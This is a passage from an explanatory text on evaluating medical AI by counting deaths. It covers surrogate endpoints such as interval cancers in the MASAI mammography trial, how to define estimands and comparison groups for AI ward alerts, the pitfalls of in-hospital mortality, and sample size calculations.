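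The bias shrinks as trials grow. In a mixed set of trials where the true slope was zero, the average estimated slope was 0.46 with 20,000 people per arm and 0.12 with 100,000. So a surrogate needs several very large trials that also counted deaths. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is little need for the surrogate by the time those trials exist.

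### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest completed test of a surrogate in medical AI is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which studied breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden.

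The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Investigators randomized 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers.

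| Result | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* nevertheless presents the reduction as a finding, as other reports did.

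MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The investigators decided beforehand to accept an increase in interval cancers of less than 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. Showing a reduction would have required an upper limit below 1.00. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the investigators as saying that the trial "was not powered to show superiority".

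Non-inferiority is still a useful result because the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. A country short of radiologists could save a great deal of their time, and interval cancers would be unlikely to rise by a fifth or more.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers, whether or not those cancers would ever have caused harm.

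### Is interval cancer a good surrogate?

Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Some evidence supports this. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* notes that in the randomized trials of screening, a low interval cancer rate was one predictor of a later fall in breast cancer deaths. Copenhagen also had fewer interval cancers than the Danish island of Funen in its first three screening rounds, and a larger fall in deaths among the women it screened.

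The interval cancer rate also has an advantage over a simple count of the cancers found, which rises with overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that grows so slowly it would never cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime, and it exposes a woman to surgery or drugs that cannot help her. Finding such cancers does little to lower the interval cancer rate, because they would be very unlikely to turn up between screening rounds anyway. Webb and colleagues describe two trials of chest X-rays in which screening found more lung cancers without reducing deaths.

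The interval cancer rate doesn't measure the harm of overdiagnosis, and some overdiagnosis is possible in MASAI. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance, and some would have appeared at the next screening. The rest might never have appeared. In a comment that the Science Media Centre published on the 2023 interim results, one expert suggested comparing the types of cancer in the two groups, since a similar mix would make overdiagnosis less of a concern. Hernström and colleagues found a fairly similar mix. Cancers in situ, which have not yet invaded nearby tissue, made up 20% of the cancers found with AI and 17% of those found without. The increase in cancers in situ included 12 more of the highest grade and no more of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless.

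Lead-time bias can make earlier diagnosis appear to lengthen life when it doesn't. Suppose a woman's cancer would have caused symptoms at 62 and killed her at 66. Software finds it at 60, but treatment works no better than it would have two years later, and she still dies at 66. She now survives six years after diagnosis instead of four, and the trial records one fewer interval cancer, but the only change for her is two more years as a cancer patient. Counting deaths from the day of randomization avoids this bias.

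Prentice worked through a similar case, with "advanced" breast cancer as the surrogate. The category has to be broad enough that women outside it hardly ever die of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it die at the same rate however doctors screened them. Interval cancers do not clearly meet either condition. They may fail the first because some women die of cancers that screening did find. They may fail the second because, if AI mostly catches the aggressive cancers, the interval cancers that remain will be less deadly than those in the comparison group. There is a hint of this in MASAI, where 43 women in the AI group had interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, against 59 in the other group. Catching more of the aggressive cancers would be good news, but a rough confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so this difference too could be chance.

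Trial-level evidence does not settle the question either. An unscreened group has no interval cancers by definition, so the classic trials of screening against no screening cannot show whether reducing interval cancers by a given amount reduces deaths by a given amount. Researchers have instead compared reductions in deaths with reductions in late-stage cancers, and the results vary. IARC's *Cancer screening metrics* (2024), which summarizes a review of 41 trials of screening for several cancers, reports that breast screening reduced deaths much less than it reduced late-stage cancers. Webb and colleagues cite a comparison of Swedish counties that found the opposite pattern, with a 41% reduction in deaths and a 24% reduction in advanced cancers, though it defined "advanced" differently.

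Lång seems right that a method that truly reduces interval cancers probably prevents some deaths. But "very good" is too strong for a measure that can't yet be used to estimate how many. The number may be small. Suppose AI really did prevent 11 interval cancers, that a quarter of those women would otherwise have died of the disease, and that earlier treatment saved half of that quarter. AI would then have saved one or two lives among 53,000 women. Live Science nevertheless described MASAI as the first demonstration that AI improves the outcomes of patients with breast cancer.

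### What EDITH will measure

A much larger British trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives May 2026 as the planned start of enrolment. Each clinic day, a centre will use one of three methods: two human readers, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that sorts mammograms first so that only the riskier ones get two readers.

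EDITH's primary outcomes are the share of women found to have cancer at screening and the share recalled for more tests. Its investigators will regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure taken from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will do the main analysis before they have data on interval cancers, so it will count any overdiagnosed cancers as successes.

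Later results should be more informative, because the secondary outcomes include interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screening round. If AI is only finding the same cancers sooner, the total found among women who had two human readers should catch up at the next round. A lasting gap would make overdiagnosis the likelier explanation. With some 220,000 women per group, EDITH should also estimate the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. Its listed outcomes do not include breast cancer deaths.

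### Polyps in the colon

Polyp detection is a weaker surrogate, used for software that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. A polyp is a growth on the bowel wall, and some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Doctors usually remove the polyps they find, so nobody learns which ones would have become dangerous. Polyp detection is therefore closer to the number of cancers found in MASAI than to the interval cancer rate.

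The same increase in the adenoma detection rate can prevent very different numbers of cancers. Suppose AI increases the number of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 350 to 430 per 1,000. If the extra 80 patients had large adenomas, one in ten of which would have become a cancer, the software prevents eight cancers. If they had tiny ones, one in 400 of which would have become a cancer, it prevents 0.2, and the 80 patients may have to come back for more colonoscopies.

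Even cancer stage, which is closer to death than a polyp count, is a doubtful substitute for deaths in colorectal screening. IARC reports that late-stage cancers and deaths appeared only weakly related in colorectal screening trials. One possible reason is that removing a polyp prevents a cancer instead of shifting it to an earlier stage. Trials that followed patients for years and counted cancers and deaths would best support polyp detection.

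### When a process measure is enough

Sometimes investigators can count how many more patients receive a treatment, without measuring deaths or a surrogate. This is enough if earlier trials have shown that the treatment prevents deaths, and AI does nothing except get it to more of the patients who need it. Suppose 10,000 patients are eligible for a treatment that saves one in 50, and AI increases the share who get it from 60% to 75%. Another 1,500 patients receive it, and about 30 of them survive who would otherwise have died.

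The calculation works only if the earlier trials counted deaths. In 1988, an AI tool that put more heart-attack patients on encainide would have scored well on the share of patients treated, but would have caused roughly one death for every 21 extra patients. The extra patients also have to resemble those in the earlier trials. If doctors had been leaving out healthier patients, who benefit half as much, the AI would save 15 lives instead of 30. Investigators must also subtract any deaths caused by treating false alarms, and count treatments given rather than alerts, since staff ignore some of them.

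Similar reasoning can justify replacing one test with another. Webb and colleagues describe how a newer stool test for bowel cancer replaced an older one without a trial measuring its effect on deaths. Trials had already shown that screening with the older test reduced deaths. More people were willing to take the newer test, and its positive results more often meant cancer or an advanced adenoma.

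MASAI supports a comparable change. Trials already provide evidence that mammography reduces breast cancer deaths, so a method that misses about as many cancers with 44% fewer readings is a reasonable replacement for two human readers. A claim that the new method saves more lives would need further evidence.

An early warning system on a hospital ward rarely meets these conditions. One alert may lead to antibiotics, another to a transfer to intensive care, and a third to a conversation about whether the patient wants resuscitation. Earlier trials may have tested some of these responses, but no single process measure covers all of them.

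## How to write a question about deaths that a trial can answer

To measure a ward alert's net effect on survival, investigators have to count deaths. They must first decide whose deaths to count, over what period, and compared with what alternative. Claims about medical AI often don't specify these things, including the common claim that a model has more medical knowledge than a doctor.

### From a contest to an estimand

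An exam could determine whether a model knows more medicine than a doctor, but a trial needs a different question. The table shows how to build that question one decision at a time.

| Decision | The question so far |
|---|---|
| Count deaths instead of correct answers | Does this model save lives? |
| Name the users | Do fewer patients die when ward staff see the model's alerts? |
| Name the alternative | Do fewer die than when staff see only the hospital's existing early warning score? |
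| Name the patients | Is that true of adults admitted to general medical and surgical wards? |
| Define the deaths and the period | Do fewer of them die of any cause within 30 days of admission? |
| Choose a summary | How many fewer, or more, die per 1,000? |
| Allow for later events | How many fewer, or more, whether or not staff respond to the alerts? |

An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the patients, the intervention, the comparison, the outcome and the time period. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an international guideline for drug trials adopted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that an estimand compares what would happen to the same patients under each kind of care. An estimate is the number that one trial produces, such as "six fewer deaths per 1,000".

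The last row of the table, which people most often forget, covers events that happen after a trial begins and change what a patient's outcome means. Statisticians call these intercurrent events. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in emergency bowel surgery that used a heart monitor and a set of rules to guide how much fluid patients received. Some patients never had the operation, because they recovered or became too ill. The monitor could not help them, and including them would have pulled the measured effect towards zero, so the investigators estimated the effect in patients who would have surgery whichever group they were in. They kept patients whose doctors did not follow the rules, because doctors would sometimes ignore the rules in ordinary practice too.

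Similar decisions come up in trials on a ward. CONCERN, the early warning system based on nurses' record-keeping, shows only a grey icon until it has 12 hours of data. Investigators could reasonably leave out patients in both groups who go home before then, because nobody has seen a prediction for them, but they should keep patients whose alerts the staff ignored.

Kahan and colleagues report that medicine regulators in Europe, the United States and several other countries now require estimands in applications. Hopewell and colleagues report that the experts who revised the CONSORT checklist for trial reports in 2025 considered requiring them too, but did not reach consensus.

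### What staff receive and what they have to do

To identify an intervention, a trial's question needs the model's version and settings as well as its name. For the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues specify version 2.0 of the tool, running the May 2025 release of GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is, and it can change the medical advice the model gives. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases. When the cases included examination findings, its leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1. The average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to 26.

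Few trial reports are as specific as the Kenyan one. Of the 74 that Ko and colleagues reviewed, only 17 fully identified the model version, and only 20 gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. A hospital that read a less specific report and bought a model of the same name might get something quite different, since even the name GPT-4 covers several models that perform differently.

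The threshold matters just as much for an early warning system. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for the CONCERN trial. It gives the share of patients with a yellow icon as 20–25% in one passage and 10% in another. On a ward of 30 patients, that would mean six or seven yellow icons in the first case and three in the second.

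Investigators also have to state who sees the output and what those people must do. Nurses and doctors on the ward see CONCERN's icons, and nursing directors see them on a dashboard. In the Taiwanese trial of an ECG model, the attending physician got a smartphone message. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the message named the patient, warned of a high risk of death and said "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions," which the physician had to interpret.

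A model whose alerts require a response is a different intervention from the same model without that requirement. Suppose hospital A only displays an alert, while hospital B also requires a nurse to examine the patient within 30 minutes. The model has the same AUC in both. If staff act on 60% of alerts at A and 90% at B, patients at B get 50% more treatments. But with 30 alerts a day and 20 minutes for each, the required examinations take B's nurses ten hours a day, and other patients wait. A trial at A could not show whether B's patients would do better or worse.

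Training is part of the intervention too. The CONCERN plan included a 30-minute session for nurses and doctors, posters, pocket cards, and a few "champions" on each ward to help their colleagues. A hospital that installs the software without these is using an intervention the trial did not test.

Alerts take up staff time that other patients may need, so investigators should count deaths among all patients on a ward. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that staff might overlook patients with a green icon. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and the extra attention saves six of them, but three of the other 900 die because nurses were busy elsewhere. Investigators who counted deaths only among flagged patients would report six lives saved, when the net number for the ward was three.

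### Choosing the comparison

| Comparison group | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| Usual care | Whether adding the model changes deaths in hospitals as they now work |
| An older early warning score | Whether the new model is better than the score it would replace |
| Clinicians with ordinary search tools | Whether the model's advice adds to what clinicians can look up |
| The model alone | Whether the clinician's judgement adds anything to the model |

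The choice of comparison group can greatly change the size of the effect. Suppose 44 of 1,000 patients die in hospitals with no warning score, 40 die where staff use an older score and 36 die where they use a new model. The seller could truthfully advertise eight fewer deaths per 1,000, but a British hospital should expect only four fewer because it already has to use a score.

In Kenya, clinicians in the comparison group used the same electronic record system with AI Consult switched off, and they kept their usual sources of information. This separates the model's effect from that of the record system. If the comparison group had used paper notes, a benefit might have come from tidier records.

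Usual care also changes over time, and doctors in the comparison group can now ask a chatbot about a difficult case. Suppose a model's advice lowers deaths from 40 to 34 per 1,000, but doctors treating a third of the comparison patients get equally good advice from a chatbot. Deaths in the comparison group then fall to 38 per 1,000, and the trial finds a difference of four deaths per 1,000 instead of six. The smaller difference is the right one for a manager whose doctors already use chatbots, but it understates the total effect of advice from language models. Investigators should therefore state whether doctors in the comparison group may use chatbots, and record how often they do.

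Testing the model alone comes closest to the original contest between model and doctor. On a hospital ward, it would mean treating patients on the model's orders with nobody able to overrule them, which few ethics committees are likely to approve. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, object that contests between AI and clinicians seldom reflect how hurriedly clinicians make decisions in practice. A contest may be more practical for a narrow, low-risk decision, such as whether to renew a prescription.

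### When staff ignore the model or its developer changes it

Investigators have to decide beforehand how the question will handle ignored alerts. Under a treatment policy strategy, they treat ignored alerts as part of model-guided care and count every patient, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. Fosset and colleagues use this strategy in a sample estimand for a sepsis model, with death within 30 days as the outcome. Kahan and colleagues add the condition that clinicians would also ignore alerts in ordinary practice. If nurses missed alerts only because the trial's paperwork kept them busy, the result would not apply to hospitals without that paperwork.

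Under a hypothetical strategy, investigators estimate what would have happened if staff had responded to every alert. Suppose model-guided care prevents six deaths per 1,000 patients and staff respond to 60% of alerts. If the ignored alerts were as useful as the others, a full response would prevent ten. If staff ignored only false alarms, a full response would still prevent six, minus any deaths from needless treatment. Investigators cannot tell from the trial's data which is true.

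Investigators who choose this strategy also need to say what would make staff respond every time, since hiring more nurses might affect patients differently from disciplining current staff. *Are estimands being correctly used?* (2025), a review of British trial protocols, found 15 that used a hypothetical strategy for patients who did not follow their treatment. Eleven of the 15 did not explain how the imagined situation would arise.

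Ignored alerts cause a different problem in a non-inferiority trial, the design that MASAI used. If such a trial compares two warning scores and nobody looks at either, patients will do equally well with both, and the new score will be judged non-inferior. The FDA guideline warns of this and suggests that investigators choose an estimand more sensitive to a real difference. For a ward trial, they could add a second estimand for the effect when staff respond to alerts.

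The trial question also needs to specify how to handle updates to the model. Suppose version 1.0 prevents two deaths per 1,000 patients in the first half of a trial and version 1.1 prevents eight in the second half. The average of five describes what a hospital gets when it buys a service that the developer keeps improving, if later updates are about as good, but it doesn't describe the effect of either version. Fosset and colleagues show the alternative of estimating how many patients would have died if version 1.0 had stayed in use throughout. That estimate requires a statistical model of how patients' condition changes, and its accuracy depends on that model.

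For most hospitals, it is more useful to test the service with its updates, because that is what they will have. But the investigators need to decide in advance which updates count as part of the same intervention. They might include a recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match recent patients, but treat a new kind of model as a new intervention. Language models change so quickly that Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark".

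### Deaths from any cause or from one cause

All-cause mortality requires no judgement about why someone died, and it includes deaths that the intervention itself causes. Suppose a sepsis alert lowers sepsis deaths from 20 to 15 per 1,000 patients, but the extra antibiotics and transfers raise other deaths from 20 to 25. A count of sepsis deaths would show a 25% reduction, even though total deaths would remain at 40 per 1,000.

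A sepsis alert can also change the recorded cause of death. Doctors who have seen the alert may look harder for infection and record sepsis more often, so deaths attributed to sepsis could rise even if the alert saved lives. Official definitions change too. Fosset and colleagues point out that when experts redefined sepsis in 2016, models built on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

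Cause-specific mortality is more useful when an intervention mainly affects one disease and that disease causes a small share of deaths. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 women in a screening programme die within ten years, 300 of them from breast cancer, and better screening would save 30. That is 10% of the breast cancer deaths but only 1% of all deaths, a change that chance could easily hide. Investigators would do best to make breast cancer deaths the primary outcome and report all deaths as well. For a ward alert, which may affect almost any illness, all-cause mortality is the better primary outcome.

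Some studies of early warning scores count only "unexpected" deaths. An alert can easily lower this count without preventing a death. If a warning leads the doctor to tell the family that a patient is dying, the death no longer counts as unexpected. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026), a review of the score that British hospitals use, found ten studies that reported deaths from all causes and four that reported unexpected deaths. Most covered only deaths in hospital, but one counted deaths over 90 days and another over 72 hours. A summary might describe them all as studies of "mortality".

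### Where and when patients die

Hospitals know who died on their wards, so in-hospital mortality is easy to measure. But it excludes deaths after discharge, and staff decide when to discharge patients. A hospital can lower its in-hospital mortality by discharging dying patients to a hospice or by sending patients home sooner.

In the following example, each row describes 1,000 similar patients. In the first three rows, the same 60 patients die on the same days.

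| What happens | Deaths in hospital | Deaths elsewhere by day 30 | All deaths by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Alerts lead staff to move 10 dying patients to a hospice | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Staff also send home 4 patients who die there | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Alerts lead to treatment that saves 6 patients | 34 | 20 | 54 |

Moving ten dying patients to a hospice lowers in-hospital mortality by 25%, while saving six patients lowers it by 15%. A trial that counted only deaths in hospital would therefore favour the alert that led to the moves, even though it saved nobody. Moving may still benefit patients who would prefer to die in a hospice, but it does not prevent their deaths.

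A hospital's in-hospital mortality can fall because more dying patients are discharged to hospices. *A Hospice Transitions Program for Patients in the Emergency Department* (2024) describes a large American hospital where staff learned to identify dying patients in the emergency department and arrange hospice care for them. In-hospital mortality fell in the group that the programme covered. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* (2024) compares safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients, with other hospitals. Patients with sepsis died in hospital more often at safety-net hospitals, but they did not die more often within 30 days. One likely reason is that the other hospitals discharged more patients to hospices. More than half of the safety-net hospitals that ranked as low-performing on in-hospital deaths no longer did when the researchers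 counted deaths over 30 days.

Over time, deaths can also shift from the hospital to the period after discharge. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018) covers patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. For heart failure and pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell in years when deaths after discharge were rising. A hospital that introduced an AI model during those years and counted only deaths in hospital would have seen an improvement.

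The rate of deaths per inpatient day can mislead in the opposite direction. The CONCERN protocol based the trial's size on 37.5 deaths per 10,000 inpatient days and an average stay of about six days. With those figures, 10,000 patients spend 60,000 days in hospital and 225 of them die. If an alert shortened the average stay to 5.4 days and changed nothing else, the same 225 deaths would occur over 54,000 days. The rate would rise to 41.7 per 10,000 days, which would make the alert look harmful.

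A fixed period avoids both problems, provided investigators count deaths wherever they occur. The period should start at randomization or admission. Starting at discharge would leave out everyone who died in hospital, and starting at the first alert would leave patients under usual care with no start date unless the model ran silently in the background.

Whether to count deaths at 30 days or 90 depends on how long the effect takes to appear and whether it lasts. Suppose ten patients would die on day 10 without an alert that sends them to intensive care. With the alert, six recover and four die on day 40. The alert appears to have saved ten people at 30 days, but only six at 90. The longer period is more accurate here, but it includes more deaths that nothing on the ward could have prevented, which makes a real effect harder to detect. For a ward alert, it is sensible to make 30-day mortality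 the primary outcome and also report deaths by day 90.

### Deaths after a decision for comfort care

Some patients or their families decide to stop treatment that might prolong life and treat only pain and distress. A model that predicts death can make this decision more common. Fosset and colleagues describe a trial by Manz and colleagues in which cancer doctors received predictions of death and prompts to act on them. The doctors had more conversations with high-risk patients about what those patients wanted from their care.

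If such a conversation leads a patient to decline a ventilator and die on day 20 instead of day 35, model-guided care adds a death to the 30-day count, though the patient may have preferred that outcome. The patient would have died by day 90 under either kind of care, so a 90-day count is less affected by decisions that shorten life by days or weeks.

Excluding everyone who chose comfort care can make a model appear to prevent deaths when it doesn't. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients die in each group. In the usual-care group, 15 of those who died had chosen comfort care, compared with 25 in the model-guided group, because the alerts started more conversations. Excluding these patients leaves 45 deaths under usual care and 35 under model-guided care.

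A trial can safely exclude patients who chose comfort care before they entered it, because the model cannot have influenced that choice. The CONCERN protocol excludes hospice and palliative care patients, and an exclusion like that should depend on their status at admission. American officials faced the same problem when they designed public death rates for hospitals. *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization* says they worried that leaving out all hospice patients would tempt hospitals to enrol high-risk patients in hospice too early. From 2008, the published 30-day rates left out only patients who had enrolled in hospice before or on their first day in hospital.

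The primary analysis should include every death after randomization, whether or not the patient chose comfort care. Investigators should also record when patients chose comfort care and report how many did so in each group. If one group has both more deaths and more patients who chose comfort care, readers can at least see that some patients may have chosen a shorter life.

### Finding every death

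In Kenya, research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They recorded six deaths among more than 9,000 patients, but lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. Three undiscovered deaths among those 90 would have raised the total by half. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, but patients who have died cannot answer calls, so losing touch with patients is a serious problem for any trial that counts deaths by phone.

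Losing touch with a patient doesn't change the trial's question, because the investigators still want to know whether that person died, even though the outcome is missing. Six of the 81 protocols in the British review wrongly treated missing outcomes as part of the question by classing them as intercurrent events.

Where a country keeps a reliable death registry, investigators can match patients to it by an identity number, or by name and date of birth, and learn of deaths at home, in a hospice or in another hospital. They have to wait until the registry is complete for the period, and some matches will fail. If the registry misses 5% of deaths in both groups, 40 and 34 deaths per 1,000 would be recorded as 38 and about 32. The ratio stays the same and the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.7. Using the registry for one group and hospital records for the other would be much worse, because the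 group with the better records would seem to have more deaths.

Identity numbers do not help with patients who move abroad, and some countries register many deaths late or never. In those countries, investigators may need home visits or several telephone contacts for each patient. They should agree on these when the patient enrols, and follow up both groups in the same way.

### Three finished questions

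The first invented case is an alert for hospital wards.

> Among all adults admitted to general medical and surgical wards in the participating hospitals, how many more or fewer per 1,000 die of any cause, in or out of hospital, within 30 days of admission when staff use version 3 of the alert than when they use the hospital's existing early warning score? The alert marks the riskiest 3% of patients in red for nurses and doctors. A nurse with 30 minutes' training must examine each of these patients within half an hour. The comparison includes every patient, whether or not staff respond. Version 3 can be recalibrated during the trial but not replaced with a new kind of model.

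This question suits a hospital that already has a warning score and wants to know whether to replace it. Because both the model and the required examination are new, the trial could not show which of them saved lives. To separate their effects, investigators would need a third group in which nurses had to examine patients flagged by the old score.

In the second case, a language model advises doctors in an emergency department.

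> Among people aged 65 or over who arrive with breathlessness, chest pain or fever, how many more or fewer per 1,000 die within 30 days of arrival if the record system shows their doctor comments from a named release of the model than if it shows none? Deaths count whatever their cause and wherever they happen. The doctor has had an hour's training and must answer any red comment before deciding where the patient goes next, but may reject the advice. Doctors in both groups may use their usual search tools and chatbots. Each patient counts in the group of the first doctor to see them, even if another doctor takes over or the first one ignores the comments.

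The age limit is there because deaths are rare in younger outpatients. Only 1.5% of the patients in the Kenyan trial were over 55, which helps explain why so few died. With this limit, the answer would apply only to older emergency patients. The question also has to specify the system prompt and settings of the "named release", for the reasons Ko and colleagues give.

The third case is a chatbot that patients use themselves.

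> Adults who own a smartphone and have just left hospital after treatment for heart failure are randomly assigned to be offered either a named version of the chatbot or only the hospital's usual leaflet and telephone line. How many more or fewer per 1,000 die in the chatbot group within 90 days of randomization, of any cause and in any place? The chatbot answers questions about symptoms and medicines, and tells users with listed danger signs to call an ambulance. A nurse shows each patient in the chatbot group how to use it. The analysis includes everyone randomized, even those who never open the chatbot or who use other chatbots. The developer may correct errors in the danger signs but may not change the underlying model.

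The word "offers" matters because some patients will never open the chatbot. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, discuss online psychological treatment, where people decide how much of a programme to use. They expect most such trials to measure the effect of giving people access. If half the patients open the chatbot and it saves 8 of every 1,000 who do, offering it saves 4 of every 1,000 patients. Excluding those who never opened it would change the population, probably in the chatbot's favour, because people too ill to pick up a phone are more likely to die.

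Heinrich and colleagues also advise measuring outcomes outside the app. Patients who die and patients who lose interest both stop logging in, and researchers can distinguish them with a death registry but not with the app's records.

### Checking a claim that AI reduces mortality

The same decisions help to test a headline, a company's announcement or a forecast. Someone who makes such a claim should be able to answer these questions:

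- Which patients does it cover, and does it include those the model did not flag?
- Which version did staff or patients use, and what did they have to do with its output?
- What did the comparison group have, and could they use other AI tools?
- Do the deaths include every cause and every place, up to a fixed day after admission or randomization?
- How many people per 1,000 died in each group, and what is the 95% confidence interval for the difference?
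- How did the investigators find the deaths, and how many patients did they lose in each group?
- Did they name this outcome in a public registry before they saw the results?
- If it is a forecast, which document will settle it, by what date, and what happens if no result has appeared by then?

The forecast "AI will cut deaths in intensive care by 8% within five years" fails most of these tests. Deaths could also fall by that much even if AI did nothing. *Changes in hospital mortality for United States intensive care unit admissions* reports that hospital mortality among these patients fell by 35% in relative terms between 1988 and 2012. That averages nearly 9% every five years, though changes in where patients went after discharge may account for part of the fall. A forecast about AI therefore has to compare groups treated at the same time, one with AI and one without.

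A better forecast would name a trial. Suppose the ward trial above admits its last patient on 30 June 2028. The 30 days of follow-up end on 30 July, and the investigators allow six months for the death registry to be updated and a year for analysis and publication. The forecast could then read, "By 31 March 2030, the trial's published report will give a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death within 30 days that lies entirely below 1." The forecast is wrong if the interval includes 1 or lies above it. It is also wrong if no report has appeared by that date, although nobody will have learned whether the alert saves lives, so a careful forecaster would estimate the probability of a missing report separately.

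## How many patients a trial needs

A trial with a precise question can still be too small to answer it. In the invented trial with 1,000 patients per arm, chance could easily explain the difference between 40 deaths and 34. Before enrolling anyone, investigators therefore calculate how many patients they need.

### Where the formula comes from

The investigators start by choosing a significance level, usually 5% two-sided, which means they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. They also choose the power, the probability that the trial will detect a real effect of a stated size. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 80% and 90% as the conventional choices. The stated size should be the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and clinicians should decide what that is, not the statistician.

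Let p1 be the death rate under usual care, p2 the death rate under model-guided care, and n the number of patients in each arm.

1. A patient either dies or survives, so the variance of one patient's outcome is p(1−p). The variance of the death rate among n patients is p(1−p)/n.
2. Chance affects both arms, so the two variances add up. The square root of the total is the standard error (SE), the typical size of the gap that chance opens between the arms.
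3. If the model does nothing, the observed difference will be more than 1.96 SE from zero in 5% of trials. That is the threshold for significance.
4. If the model works, the observed difference varies around the true one. A true difference of exactly 1.96 SE would miss the threshold half the time. For 80% power it has to be 0.84 SE larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SE below its centre.
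5. The true difference, p1 − p2, must therefore equal 2.8 SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula.

> Patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

Detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, the death rates in the Taiwanese trial of an ECG alert, requires 7.84 × 0.0759 / 0.000049, or about 12,100 patients per arm. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes 0.84 to 1.28 and increases the number of patients by about a third.

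To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients, because chance variation must also be halved and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. Detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.95% takes about 50,600 patients per arm.

### Four worked cases

| Trial | Usual care | Model-guided care | Patients per arm | Deaths in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
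| Death rates from the Taiwanese trial | 4.3% | 3.6% | 12,100 | 960 |
| Sicker hospital patients | 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 2,560 |
| Invented tool that saves 13.5 lives per 10,000 | 4.0% | 3.865% | 325,000 | 25,600 |
| Kenyan primary care, 20% fewer deaths | 0.064% | 0.051% | 550,000 | 635 |

The second trial has a larger absolute difference than the first but needs more patients, because a 10% death rate varies more by chance than a 4% one.

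Even in the best case, where the hypothetical tool would save 25 lives per 10,000 patients, a trial would need about 93,000 patients per arm. An effect this hard to detect can still be worth having, since saving 13.5 lives per 10,000 patients would mean 1,350 lives saved for every million people treated.

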